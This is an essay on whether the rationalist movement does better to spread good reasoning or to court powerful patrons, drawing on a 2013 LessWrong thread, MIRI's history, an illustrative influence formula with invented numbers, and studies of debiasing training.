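# Spreading rationality or befriending powerful people: how a rationalist movement might influence the world

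## Where the question comes from

The rationalist movement is a loose community that grew up around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members try to reason better, and many of them worry about what advanced artificial intelligence could do to humanity. The movement is small, and researchers at AI companies, government officials, and donors make most of the decisions it cares about. Its members have therefore long discussed how a small group can influence other people's decisions. One recurring answer is to help many people reason more clearly and trust that they will then decide better. Another is for some members to befriend the few people who already have money or hold office.

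Both answers appeared in a short exchange on LessWrong in July 2013. A user called gothgirl420666 had started the *"Stupid" questions thread*, modelled on a Reddit fitness forum's thread for questions people feel embarrassed to ask. The thread dates from 13 July and has 854 comments, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site. One commenter wrote that the best way for people without "optimization power" (LessWrong's term for the ability to steer the world towards the outcomes one wants) to gain it is to build relationships with people who have more of it. The commenter thought this mattered far more than most of the reasoning errors discussed on the site, and wondered why nobody there talked about how to do it well.

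The commenter guessed that LessWrong attracted people who were not especially good at such things, that the rewards came more slowly than the thrill of a new insight, and that people flinched from behaviour that looks manipulative when described explicitly, even though everyone engages in it. These guesses reflected the commenter's complaint that the site's founding essays focused too much on epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) and neglected instrumental rationality (choosing actions that achieve one's goals).

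In one reply, a user called whateverfor defended the emphasis on accurate beliefs, arguing that they get a person most of the way to any goal and that anyone who disagrees would do better on a site about the particular skill they want. The same user added that a lot of relationship-building with the powerful is "zero sum at best", closer to influence peddling than to trade. Another user, drethelin, noted that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, seemed to be friends with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, and Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. They were apparently trying to befriend powerful people themselves, though without recommending it to others. However, drethelin suspected that for an organisation, spreading rationality "might be a better way than trying to befriend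 less rational powerful people". The same user thought spreading rationality was obviously the less effective choice for an individual.

Both replies are a few sentences of opinion from pseudonymous commenters, without evidence. The rest of the discussion was mostly about whether rationalists could make powerful friends. One commenter assumed that plenty of people already try to befriend the powerful. Yosarian2 compared using deliberate reasoning in social life to running graphics on a computer's general-purpose processor, which works, but more slowly and less well than using hardware made for the job. Viliam_Bur thought slow reasoning could still help afterwards, when people review the day's encounters at home and notice, for instance, that a particular person will never like them. ChristianKl objected to the idea of a single ladder of power, arguing that what counts is knowing people who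 are powerful in the domain where you need help.

Only one commenter in this part of the thread, sdr, described a method that had worked, and only in business. Sdr asked intelligent questions about where things were heading and then listened, because few people in business think deeply about what they hear and those who do stand out. Sdr said LessWrong's readers kept steering conversations back to their pet topics, and saw a vast "inference distance" between their interests and those of the people they would need to impress. The more usual term is inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion someone is arguing for. Sdr advised them to notice when a question came from their own obsession and, if it did, to keep quiet. This is one person's testimony, but it suggests that the ideas that hold the movement together are hard to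 bring up with the people it might want to befriend.

### The movement and its organisations

According to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* entry, the blog Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, as its main authors. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and used his earlier posts as its first content. He arranged them into "sequences", essays meant to be read in order, on subjects such as probability, bias and how to change one's mind. The essayist Scott Alexander joined soon afterwards.

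The 2013 exchange took place as this first period was ending. Around that year Yudkowsky turned most of his attention to writing fan fiction, and Alexander started a blog, Slate Star Codex. Posts on LessWrong became fewer and worse, and by 2015 activity on the site was a fraction of its peak. The EA Forum entry attributes the decline partly to the two writers' departures, which suggests that a project to improve many people's reasoning had relied heavily on a few writers. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017, and activity recovered. In 2021 the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure and expanded into other projects for the community.

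MIRI is older than either blog. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. ("Singularity" is the futurists' word for the point at which machines more intelligent than people begin to transform the world.) The institute's stated purpose was at first to build such a machine, one that would improve itself and remain friendly to humans. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and mentioned plans for a book on rationality that would attract talent. Teaching rationality therefore had a recruiting purpose years before LessWrong existed.

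Wealthy people were also involved early. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that winter Thiel backed a fundraising drive that matched other people's donations. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference where researchers and futurists spoke about AI to a general audience. Timelines Wiki describes the move west as a strategic step towards the technology companies. That is plausible, but the wiki's dates deserve more trust than its explanations of motives, which often read like publicity for the institute.

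The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which began inside MIRI, runs workshops that teach people techniques for thinking and deciding. It put into practice Yudkowsky's hope, set out in 2009, of raising the general level of reasoning in society, which he called the sanity waterline. Effective altruism is a separate movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. Their causes range from global poverty and farm animals to the long-term future, and on the last of these they share many people and funders with the rationalists. The overlap was already visible on LessWrong four days before the "stupid" questions opened, when Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, posted an essay there titled *Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism*.

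Rationalists care about influence as well as being right partly because they think so much is at stake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that humanity's future could contain so many lives that slightly reducing the chance of losing it would outweigh almost any other benefit. MIRI applied similar reasoning to AI. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) said that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence would probably be the most significant event in history, and that the institute existed to help make its effect a good one.

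The question also arises because MIRI could not make advanced AI safe alone. Even if its researchers worked out how to do it, they would fail unless the people who eventually built such an AI knew about the solution, believed it and used it. Governments and funders would also affect how much time there was to find it. People who reject the premises, for example because they think smarter-than-human AI is far off or that nobody can predict the effects of acting now, have much less reason to find the question urgent. Still, any small group with large aims faces some version of it.

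### MIRI's change of strategy in 2013

Until 2012 MIRI did research, taught rationality and ran the Singularity Summit. CFAR then took over the training as a separate organisation, and Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching company, acquired the Summit, though MIRI continued to help with it. MIRI also dropped the word "Singularity" from its name. In the first three months of 2013 its staff spent dozens of hours on planning, consulted more than twenty outside advisers, and decided to put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics.

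MIRI gave two reasons for cutting outreach. First, it was not clear that more outreach would add much to what the institute had already done. Second, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn had helped to found, had begun to do the same work with a prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI did not regret its earlier outreach, which by its own account had brought its mission to thousands of people and considerably widened its networks.

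MIRI also chose mathematics partly for the sake of influence. Research on strategy, such as which AI technologies will arrive when and what anyone can usefully do about them, depends on assumptions that many academics do not share, so they tend to ignore it. But any mathematician with the right background can understand a well-stated mathematical problem and may want to solve it, whether or not they think AI is dangerous. MIRI gave the example of a draft result on its blog, which Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on within hours. The method was also cheap. A first workshop of four people in November 2012 had produced a new kind of probabilistic logic, and MIRI expected further workshops to cost about $5,000 each. One commenter in LessWrong's *Open Thread, April 15-30, 2013* thought focusing on mathematics was "probably the right move", though it had a drawback.

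This differs from both answers in the July exchange. MIRI hoped to interest a few very able specialists by offering them good problems, without first teaching them to reason or befriending them. This approach influences what experts work on, and its effects reach only as far as their research does. A mathematician can enjoy a puzzle about self-modifying programs without agreeing to anything about how companies should build AI.

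The change also complicates drethelin's comment, because by July 2013 MIRI, drethelin's example, had already handed its rationality training to CFAR and was no longer spreading rationality directly. It still needed donors and described itself as somewhat short of funds for hiring. On 23 July, ten days after the "stupid" questions thread opened, Muehlhauser announced another matching drive on LessWrong. The next day Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg posted *Making Rationality General-Interest*, which drew 114 comments, so different people in the community were pursuing the two routes in the same week.

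### One person's question and an organisation's

The commenter who started the exchange asked what an individual should do to gain power over outcomes. Drethelin's answer was partly about what an organisation should do to improve the world. These two questions can have different answers even if everyone agrees on the facts.

Whateverfor objects that such relationships are zero-sum. Suppose an investor has one free hour a week for advice about technology, and several people want it. The objection has little force for whoever gets the hour, since that person is better off. If all the candidates belong to the rationalist movement and would offer the same advice, the movement gains nothing from their competition and loses the time they spent on it. If the hour would otherwise have gone to a lobbyist with different aims, the movement does gain, but society gains only if the movement's advice is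 better than the lobbyist's, which an outsider would want to check. The objection is therefore strongest against people who claim to be acting for the world as a whole.

Drethelin gave no reason for thinking that spreading rationality suits organisations better, but there are plausible ones. Someone who spends years helping strangers reason more clearly will personally see few of the benefits, because most go to the strangers and the people affected by their choices. An organisation that exists to improve those choices can count all of these benefits as success. It can also publish an essay once and have people read it for years, as LessWrong has done with its sequences. By contrast, if Thiel trusts a particular member of MIRI's staff, the institute can influence him through that friendship only while the person works there and the two remain on good terms.

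Organisations, however, can divide the work, which individuals mostly cannot. One person has a single temperament and limited hours, and may have to choose between learning to cultivate investors and learning to write. An institute can employ both kinds of people, and for years MIRI did something close to this, publishing essays, running the Summit and cultivating donors at the same time. For an organisation, the useful question is usually where the next employee or thousand dollars would do the most good, given what it and its allies already do. MIRI approached outreach this way when it decided to leave more of it to Oxford and Cambridge.

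The personal and organisational questions come together again for people who join a movement because they share its aims. An effective altruist choosing a career wants to know what would help most, and that depends on how many others have already gone into writing, research or politics. Someone who is good at conversation and interested in finance might do more good by getting to know investors than by writing another essay on probability, even if most of their friends would do more good by writing essays. The commenters on LessWrong might well have agreed with this, but they disagreed about which of the two activities the movement as a whole had neglected, which depends on how much each activity achieves.

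## What each route is, and how to compare them

Nobody in the 2013 exchange said exactly what counted as spreading rationality or as befriending powerful people. A small group does many things that could pass for either, so someone could make one route look better by crediting it with a success, such as a good essay or a large donation, that might belong to the other. A fair comparison needs narrower definitions and some way of counting.

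### Spreading rationality

Spreading rationality means helping people reason better without telling them what to conclude. A teacher might show people how much a new piece of evidence should change their beliefs, or how to notice when they have only looked for reasons to believe what they hoped was true. They then make their own decisions about AI, charity or their careers.

Spreading rationality differs from advocacy and recruitment in what the organisers would regard as a failure. Suppose someone takes a CFAR workshop, reasons better afterwards, and decides after careful thought that the case for worrying about AI is weak. The workshop worked if the organisers wanted to spread rationality, but failed if they wanted to convince people that AI is dangerous, which is advocacy. Now suppose the person agrees that AI is dangerous but goes back to work as an accountant. An advocate would be pleased,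 but an organiser recruiting staff for MIRI would not.

One piece of writing can do all of these things. Yudkowsky hoped his planned book on rationality would both teach and recruit, and his later essays explain probability while also arguing for his views on AI. Such essays are hard to put in one category, but we can classify their effects, counting a reader who gets better at weighing evidence as a gain for rationality and one who only comes away worried about AI as a gain for advocacy.

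An advocate knows what a convert will push for, but teaching people to reason better serves the movement's aims only if better reasoners tend to make decisions that further those aims. This is plausible if the movement is right about AI. If it is wrong, good reasoners will say so, which would be useful to the world but would make it harder for MIRI to raise money.

Good reasoners can also disagree for a long time. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, held a call about the Singularity Institute (as MIRI then was) with Jaan Tallinn, by then one of its supporters. According to the notes they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits. Karnofsky compared designing safety tools so early to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI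 company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the institute's concepts would apply to whatever researchers eventually built. Tallinn suggested that people whose estimates differed should spend a day going over their evidence together. He and Karnofsky then argued by email for a week about an AI that only answers questions. Tallinn thanked Karnofsky for a scenario he had not considered, and corrected his own wording when Karnofsky questioned it. They argued as a rationality teacher would hope, but still disagreed about which kind of AI was more likely to come first and about what to do.

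### Befriending the powerful

Befriending the powerful means building a lasting relationship with someone who controls a lot of money or holds office, so that the person will listen to the group or help it on matters that neither side can list in advance. The friendship may be sincere, but it still belongs to this route if the group puts effort into it because of the person's power.

Such a relationship can bring access, the chance to be heard by someone who makes important decisions. It can also bring a patron, a wealthy or powerful person who gives the group money, introductions or protection and can withdraw them. Access alone is worth much less, since an official who takes one group's calls may take everybody's.

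Selling a service is different because a contract limits the influence it brings. A consultant who forecasts chip prices for an investor influences what the investor does about chips, but the investor owes the consultant nothing beyond what they agreed. Some of the networking advice in the 2013 thread was close to this, since the person who gave it had used it in business and joked that it led to "truckloads" of pay.

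Someone lobbying for one bill needs enough votes by a set date, and can try another legislator if one refuses. Befriending a minister may help with a bill that nobody has drafted yet. In practice lobbying and befriending overlap, because professional lobbyists keep up their contacts between bills.

A group can also try to get its own members into positions of power. A member who becomes a regulator or runs a large foundation makes decisions directly, so the group doesn't have to persuade a stranger. But the member's views may change in the job.

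### Cases that fit badly

Jaan Tallinn is the obvious test case, because he is a wealthy donor whom the movement's writing reached. In a conversation published on the Effective Altruism website (2018), he said his main early realisation was recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI able to improve its own design could quickly become far more capable. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the idea in 1965, but Tallinn found it in Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. He went on to fund between 10 and 20 organisations and projects over about a decade.

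Tallinn's own account makes this weaker evidence for spreading rationality than it appears. He said he treats arguments like programs, looks for bugs in them, and gives the conclusion some probability if he finds none. He credited this habit to years of programming and did not say that the essays had taught it to him. Yudkowsky gave him an argument that he already had the skill to check. This is a selection effect, the gain from attracting people who already reason well or already share the aim. A training effect would be a change in how people reason caused by teaching them. Yudkowsky's posts on AI also argued for a conclusion, so by the strict definition they influenced Tallinn through advocacy.

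It seems best to classify each case by what the group did, even if the person later became powerful. Yudkowsky wrote for anyone who cared to read, not for Tallinn in particular, so Tallinn's first interest counts as a result of the writing. Whatever the institute's staff did afterwards to keep his trust counts as befriending the powerful. Both may have been necessary. Tallinn told Karnofsky that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and without later contact he might have given his money to something else. Crediting his full donations to both routes would count them twice. To avoid this, we can ask only how much one more essay or one more dinner would add.

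Peter Thiel's case is clearer. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute won him as a donor and endorser while Tyler Emerson was its executive director, between 2004 and 2009. The wiki does not show how the friendship began, but it does show that Thiel backed a fundraising drive before Overcoming Bias existed, so the blog's essays cannot explain his support.

Dominic Cummings is a British political strategist who read rationalist writers but, as far as the record shows, never became a patron of anyone in the movement. On 1 March 2019 he published a blog post, *On the referendum #31* (Cummings, 2019), in which he quoted Yudkowsky on failed predictions and on the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. He told interested readers to follow Yudkowsky and called an essay by Scott Alexander "extremely good". He was chief adviser to the Prime Minister from July 2019 to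 November 2020, according to the chair's introduction at a UK parliamentary hearing on the pandemic.

Dominic Cummings had some power before he read the rationalists. He had been a special adviser at the Department for Education and had led Vote Leave, the official campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. He was also already unhappy with how governments think. Before most of the public knew his name, he called the state's decision-making "almost random" and "largely rubbish", according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020), a British non-profit newsroom. A LessWrong user who shared another of his essays, in *High-performance government (Dominic Cummings)*, noted a good amount of overlap with rationalist writers. That overlap could mean that they changed his mind or that he looked for people who agreed with him.

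The writing therefore reached Cummings, but it is unknown whether or how much it changed his reasoning. He does not count as a success for befriending the powerful, since nothing in these sources shows that the movement courted him or could ask him for anything. In the March post, he himself wrote that clever technical people greatly overestimate what prime ministers can do and how far rational argument changes minds in politics.

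A scholarly book arguing that advanced AI could be dangerous fits neither route, because it is advocacy to experts. A book teaching those experts to make better forecasts would be spreading rationality, as long as its author would be content for them to use the methods and conclude that AI is harmless. MIRI's mathematics also fits neither route.

How academics respond to an argument can depend on who else takes it seriously. Tallinn described how the philosopher Huw Price came to care about threats to humanity's survival. Price had heard the arguments many times, and explained in the *New York Times* that he began to take them seriously because someone with a reputation for being practical in software did. Price then co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Tallinn. Tallinn said he deliberately lent his reputation to arguments he thought were true but people would otherwise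 dismiss. A powerful friend can therefore make a group's writing more persuasive, so the two routes do not only compete for time.

A group could also teach reasoning to powerful people, for example by running a private workshop for ministers. This combines the method of spreading rationality with the audience of befriending the powerful, but the earlier test still applies. If the organisers would be satisfied with ministers who reason better but reject the group's advice, they are spreading rationality to a small, important group of people. If they mainly want the ministers to remember them fondly, they are befriending the powerful.

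### A formula for influence

Influence is the difference a group makes to decisions that other people take. A rough way to estimate it is to multiply five quantities:

influence = people reached × share changed × decisions each controls × net share of those decisions that serve the aim × years it lasts

People reached are those who read the essays or get to know the group's members. The share changed should include only people who would not have changed anyway, and the zero-sum objection from the *"Stupid" questions thread* applies to this share.

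The decisions each person controls can be counted in units, with one unit standing for the decisions an ordinary reader makes in a year that bear on the group's aim, such as a few donations, a vote and some choices at work. A rich investor might control thousands of units, but only if the money could go to something relevant. Job titles are a poor guide to how many units someone controls. Walker and Murray (2025), in *'Poisonous' Cummings blamed for toxic culture*, reported that the official pandemic inquiry found Cummings had made key decisions that were for the Prime Minister to make, and that Boris Johnson was content with this. For a while, anyone who could influence Cummings could therefore affect more decisions than his position suggested.

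The net share is the fraction of those decisions that help the aim minus the fraction that harm it. If 40% of a patron's relevant decisions help the aim, 10% harm it and the rest do neither, the net share is 0.3. The remark in the thread about "less rational powerful people" amounts to a claim that their net share is low.

How long influence lasts depends on the people and on what they set up. After Cummings had left, Harmer, a commenter on LessWrong, wrote that Cummings had assembled a small team of PhDs to translate complicated papers for the government's leaders. Harmer feared that the team might not last without "their patron". This is one commenter's account, but the worry applies to anything that depends on one person's favour.

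### A worked example

All the numbers below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. In the example, two groups have the same aim and budget, but one publishes essays while the other courts wealthy or powerful people.

| | Publishing group | Courting group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People reached | 100,000 readers | 20 people |
| Share changed | 1% | 5% chance for each |
| Decisions each controls | 1 unit a year | 10,000 units a year |
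| Net share that serves the aim | 1 | 0.3 |
| People who drop out each year | 5% | 20% |
| Influence over five years | about 4,520 units | about 10,100 units, on average |

The publishing group changes 1,000 readers, who contribute 1,000 units in the first year. Because 5% drop out each year, the yearly total falls to 950 in the second year and to about 815 in the fifth. The total over five years is roughly 4,520 units.

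The courting group can expect one patron, since 20 × 5% = 1. Of that patron's 10,000 units a year, a net 3,000 serve the aim. With a 20% chance of losing the patron each year, the expected contribution falls to 2,400 in the second year and about 1,230 in the fifth, for a five-year total of roughly 10,100.

On average, then, courting does a little more than twice as well, but it is risky. The chance that all 20 people decline is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and in that case the group gains nothing. The group also keeps or loses each patron's support entirely, and a patron who signs up in the first year has only about a 41% chance of still being there in the fifth.

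The 36% assumes that the 20 people decide independently. Rich people who move in the same circles may well consult each other, and then one refusal makes others more likely. The average number of patrons stays the same, but the chance of getting none rises. An institute with a year's money in the bank has good reason to worry about that, though a large foundation that can fund many such attempts may not.

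### What changes the answer

The two groups do equally well when the patron's net share is about 0.13. Courting does clearly better at 0.3 and worse at 0.1. So the comparison can depend on whether three in ten of a patron's decisions help on balance or only one in ten, which the group may have no way of knowing when the friendship begins.

The example also favors the publishing group by assuming that every decision by a changed reader serves the aim. That assumption doesn't fit well with a route that leaves people's conclusions open, since some readers will reason better and work on something else, or against the movement. If changed readers' net share is 0.5, the group's total halves to about 2,260 units, and courting has the larger total as long as a patron's net share is above about 0.07.

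A patron can also have a negative net share. For example, a group might persuade a rich man that extremely powerful AI is possible, and he might then decide to build it first. If his net share is −0.3, he sets the group's aim back by about 10,100 units over five years, more than two publishing projects of the size in the example would gain. Even one harmful patron in four can make courting worth less than publishing. If three patrons have a net share of 0.3 and the fourth has one of −0.5, the average is 0.1 and courting is worth about 3,360 units. Publishing can do harm too, but with 1,000 changed readers the foolish ones mostly have little effect on the total, unless one of them is very powerful.

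The publishing group gains on the courting group over time because its readers drop out more slowly. If the yearly losses in the example stay the same, publishing overtakes courting in the 27th year. This is irrelevant to someone who thinks the most important decisions will come within ten years, but it matters to someone planning for a century. Few people would trust a 5% yearly loss to hold for that long, though.

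All five quantities are hard to measure, and their errors multiply. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243 in the worst case, or around 12 if the errors are independent and partly cancel. With that much uncertainty, a two-to-one lead for courting means very little. Experiments on teaching can narrow the range for the share of readers changed, and political science can do something similar for the chance of winning access. The formula also leaves out the money and hours each group spends. These amounts rarely match, so anyone using the formula on real organisations should divide each total by what that group spent.

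The largest complication is that the 100,000 readers may include someone like Tallinn. Suppose one reader controls 10,000 units a year and, if won over, behaves like the patron in the example. If this reader has the same 1% chance of being won over as anyone else, the publishing group's expected total rises by only about 100 units. If the essays win this reader over, the total rises from about 4,520 to about 14,600, well above the average for courting. The two groups tie on average if the reader has about a 55% chance of being won over, or if there are about 55 such readers with a 1% chance each.

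Multiplying averages goes wrong in cases like this because it is accurate only when how powerful readers are and how easy they are to persuade do not vary together. The exact method is to calculate the product for each person and add the results. One reader can account for most of the total, so it matters whether the people whom essays win over are unusually likely to be rich, able or close to power. If they are, counting readers will badly understate what the publishing group achieves.

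## The case for spreading better reasoning, and whether reasoning can be taught

The worked example assumed that the publishing group changed how 1% of its readers reason, and that everything those readers then did served the aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended similar claims in *The Craft and the Community*, a series of essays he published on LessWrong in the spring of 2009. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people can learn to reason better. Whether better reasoners go on to help the right causes has been tested much less.

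### Yudkowsky's argument

One essay in the series, *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, makes the case most directly. It rests on four claims:

1. Many good causes need supporters who reason unusually well.
2. People can learn to reason better.
3. Some of those who learn will find their way to these causes.
4. Each cause gains by teaching reasoning, even if most of the people it teaches go elsewhere.

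Yudkowsky's examples of such causes were atheism, the legalisation of marijuana and his own institute. He thought seeing the case for any of them took a little more rationality than usual. On marijuana, he wished people were more aware of their own motives and more easily moved by inconvenient facts. The claim applies to bystanders as well as supporters, since a campaign also benefits from voters who can follow its reasons but never join it.

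He called MIRI an unusually extreme case. By his account, the institute's work had made little progress for years before he took on the job of creating rationalists out of frustration. This is a founder's explanation of his own organisation's struggles. Its appeals might have stalled because listeners reasoned badly, or because the evidence was thin or the danger seemed remote. In his 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, Holden Karnofsky followed the institute's arguments closely and still disagreed with them.

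Invented numbers can illustrate the claim that every cause gains. Suppose ten causes can each teach 100 people, and one in every 100 people taught ends up supporting each cause. If only one cause teaches, it gains one supporter, and so does each of the other nine. If all ten teach, each gains ten supporters. They can also save effort by sharing teaching material.

However, a cause that stops teaching still gets nine supporters from the others. Yudkowsky saw that this could become a commons problem, in which everyone relies on a shared resource and nobody maintains it. He thought whoever ran the shared material could simply stop mentioning any group that refused to tell its recruits about other causes. That remedy assumes somebody has the authority to run the material and decide who is cooperating.

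He also said that the people doing the teaching would have to stop talking about their own cause while they taught, "even though it is the best cause ever", and take arguments about priorities to a separate forum. His reason was partly psychological. Someone had told him that the X-Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for technical feats, did very well with rich individuals by telling them "Here is a cool thing you can do", whereas another organisation had little luck telling people that its project was the best thing they could do. Calling something the best raises the burden of proof and invites people to compare it with every other good thing they know. Effective altruists, by contrast, have made comparing causes a central activity.

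The other essays in the series express less confidence that anyone knew how to teach rationality. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "data poverty" from an essay by Gillian Russell on the martial arts. Students who rarely get to test their skills in a real fight come to trust their teacher, the traditions of the school and the years they have invested. He thought psychotherapy had suffered from the same problem, because without good tests, therapists gained prestige by founding new schools and attracting students.

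He therefore wanted three sorts of test for teachers of rationality. The first was reputational. A teacher might run a successful hedge fund, for example, though nobody could tell exactly which skill had made it succeed. The second was an experimental test that could be given to each of a hundred students. The third was a test that an organisation could rely on even when people had strong reasons to cheat. In 2009 he was asking for such evidence and didn't claim to have it.

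### Training in one sitting

Psychologists have looked for such evidence in experiments on debiasing, or reducing the systematic errors people make in judgement and decisions. Teaching people that these errors exist has not been enough to reduce them, according to the literature review *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*. Researchers therefore moved on to methods that make people practise, such as asking them why their first judgement might be wrong.

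Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single training session could have a lasting effect. An American agency that funds research for the intelligence services paid for the work and chose biases it thought affected intelligence analysis. In the first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh took a test of three biases: confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already believes), the fundamental attribution error (blaming someone's character for what their situation caused), and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than other people).

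The researchers then randomly assigned each person to watch a 30-minute video or play a detective game lasting about an hour. The video defined the biases, acted them out and suggested ways to avoid them. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tempted them into the same errors. They then got a personal score for their errors and practice questions with immediate feedback.

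Everyone took another version of the test straight afterwards and a third version online eight weeks later. The game reduced the overall bias score by about 46% at first and 35% after eight weeks, while the video reduced it by 19% and 20%. A second experiment covered three other biases with 238 people and followed up after twelve weeks. The game's reduction fell from 32% to 24% and the video's from 26% to 19%. In the first experiment, the game taught only three of the six kinds of confirmation bias on the test, but players also improved on the other three.

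Immediately after training, people who had watched the video were better than the players at recognising and naming the biases, scoring 69 out of 100 on average against 59, but they were more biased than the players. Knowing about biases is evidently a different skill from avoiding them, and an essay about biases is more like the video than the game.

These gains may be smaller than they appear. Morewedge and colleagues compared the game with the video and had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. About a fifth of the participants skipped the follow-up. Several of the researchers had developed the first game, although independent analysts checked the data and confirmed the results.

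### From a test to a decision

The usual objection to this kind of training is that people apply it when they know they are being tested and forget it otherwise. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this objection in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*. They offered the detective game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, and 316 of 318 signed up. The students then did an unannounced exercise about a motor-racing team in a separate course with different teachers.

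The exercise is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. A student must decide whether to race when the engine might fail. The story and the money favour racing, but two graphs, read together, show that the engine is almost certain to fail at that day's temperature. A student who finds nothing clear in the first graph and stops there will probably race.

Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% made the worse choice, which was to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't played. Trained students were therefore about 19% less likely to choose racing, which is the figure in the published version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. (The accepted manuscript's abstract gives 29%, which doesn't match its own percentages.) Students who had played six or seven weeks earlier did slightly worse than those who had played in the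 previous eleven days, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Students picked their own training sessions instead of being assigned at random, and the ones who picked early may have been more careful people. The trained group did score higher on a short test of whether people check their first intuition. The effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores, grades and other differences. It also remained among the 50 students who played within a day of the exercise, before or after, though that is a small group. The researchers have since acknowledged, in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, that the finding rests on a single field experiment.

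Even so, this experiment comes closer than the others to a decision made outside a test. Thirteen fewer students in every hundred made the wrong choice, which is a worthwhile gain. But more than half the trained students still raced, and the exercise was designed to trigger the error they had just practised avoiding.

National risk analysts estimate the chance of floods, wars and pandemics for governments, and a movement worried about catastrophe would like to improve such judgements. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave 71 of these analysts and 118 master's students a 40-minute session at a conference or in class. The sample included more than half of the national risk analysts in an unnamed European country. The session explained several biases and then used the racing exercise as a lesson.

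Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones. The analysts had been less biased to begin with, even outside their own field, which the researchers hadn't expected. But the second test came directly after the session, and again there was no untrained comparison group. Nobody checked whether the analysts' next forecasts were any better.

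### A whole semester

Longer courses might do more than a single session. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared students in a university critical thinking class with students in other introductory philosophy classes, 397 in all. The class taught five rules, including to ignore money you can't get back, to consider what else you could do with what you have, and not to infer a cause from a correlation alone.

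The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Almost everyone could see the mistake, and students committed to the rule in front of one another. For the rest of the semester, the teacher gave them harder cases, mixed together so that they had to notice which rule applied. Each rule also had a jingle, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses", meaning that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

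The class produced large gains, of more than 0.8 standard deviations, on four of the five rules. These gains lasted at least 16 months after the class ended, on questions the students had not seen before. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely. An earlier study of 395 students found similar results after 19 weeks, but it could not rule out that the class had made students sceptical of everything. The 2026 study added questions to check for that.

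Students in the two groups had signed up for different courses, so they may have differed in ways that a test at the start of the semester would miss. The study again measured the outcome with a survey. Still, the size and duration of the gains make this the most encouraging evidence that a patient teacher can change how people reason.

| Researchers | Training | Comparison | What they measured | Last test |
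| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morewedge and colleagues | Game or video, one session | Game against video | Bias scales | 8 or 12 weeks |
| Sellier and colleagues | Same game | Students who had not yet played | One choice in a class exercise | About 7 weeks |
| Heerma van Voss and colleagues | 40-minute session | Same people beforehand | Bias scales | Same session |
| Bishop and colleagues | One-semester class | Other philosophy classes | Survey questions | 16 months |

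None of these researchers recorded what people later did with their money, votes or careers, which are the decisions the movement wants to influence.

### How much the whole literature supports

The best overall estimate is smaller than those from the individual studies. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 trials used to calculate the average effect, trained students scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than untrained ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained students, with a plausible range of about 56% to 65%.

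All 54 trials had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods, and there were some signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true gain could be smaller. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article about the work for general readers, the team also reported that confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge". Students could understand the bias well and still look for evidence that they were right.

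That is hard to reconcile with the three experiments in which training did reduce confirmation bias. Morewedge and Irene Scopelliti worked on all three, and two of them used the same game as training. The game may be unusually good, since the 2025 team also found that games did better than lectures. Or before-and-after tests may overstate the training's effect. Bishop and colleagues are independent of that group, but they did not teach their students about confirmation bias. A trial run by people with no connection to the game, with participants randomly assigned to play it or to go untrained, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

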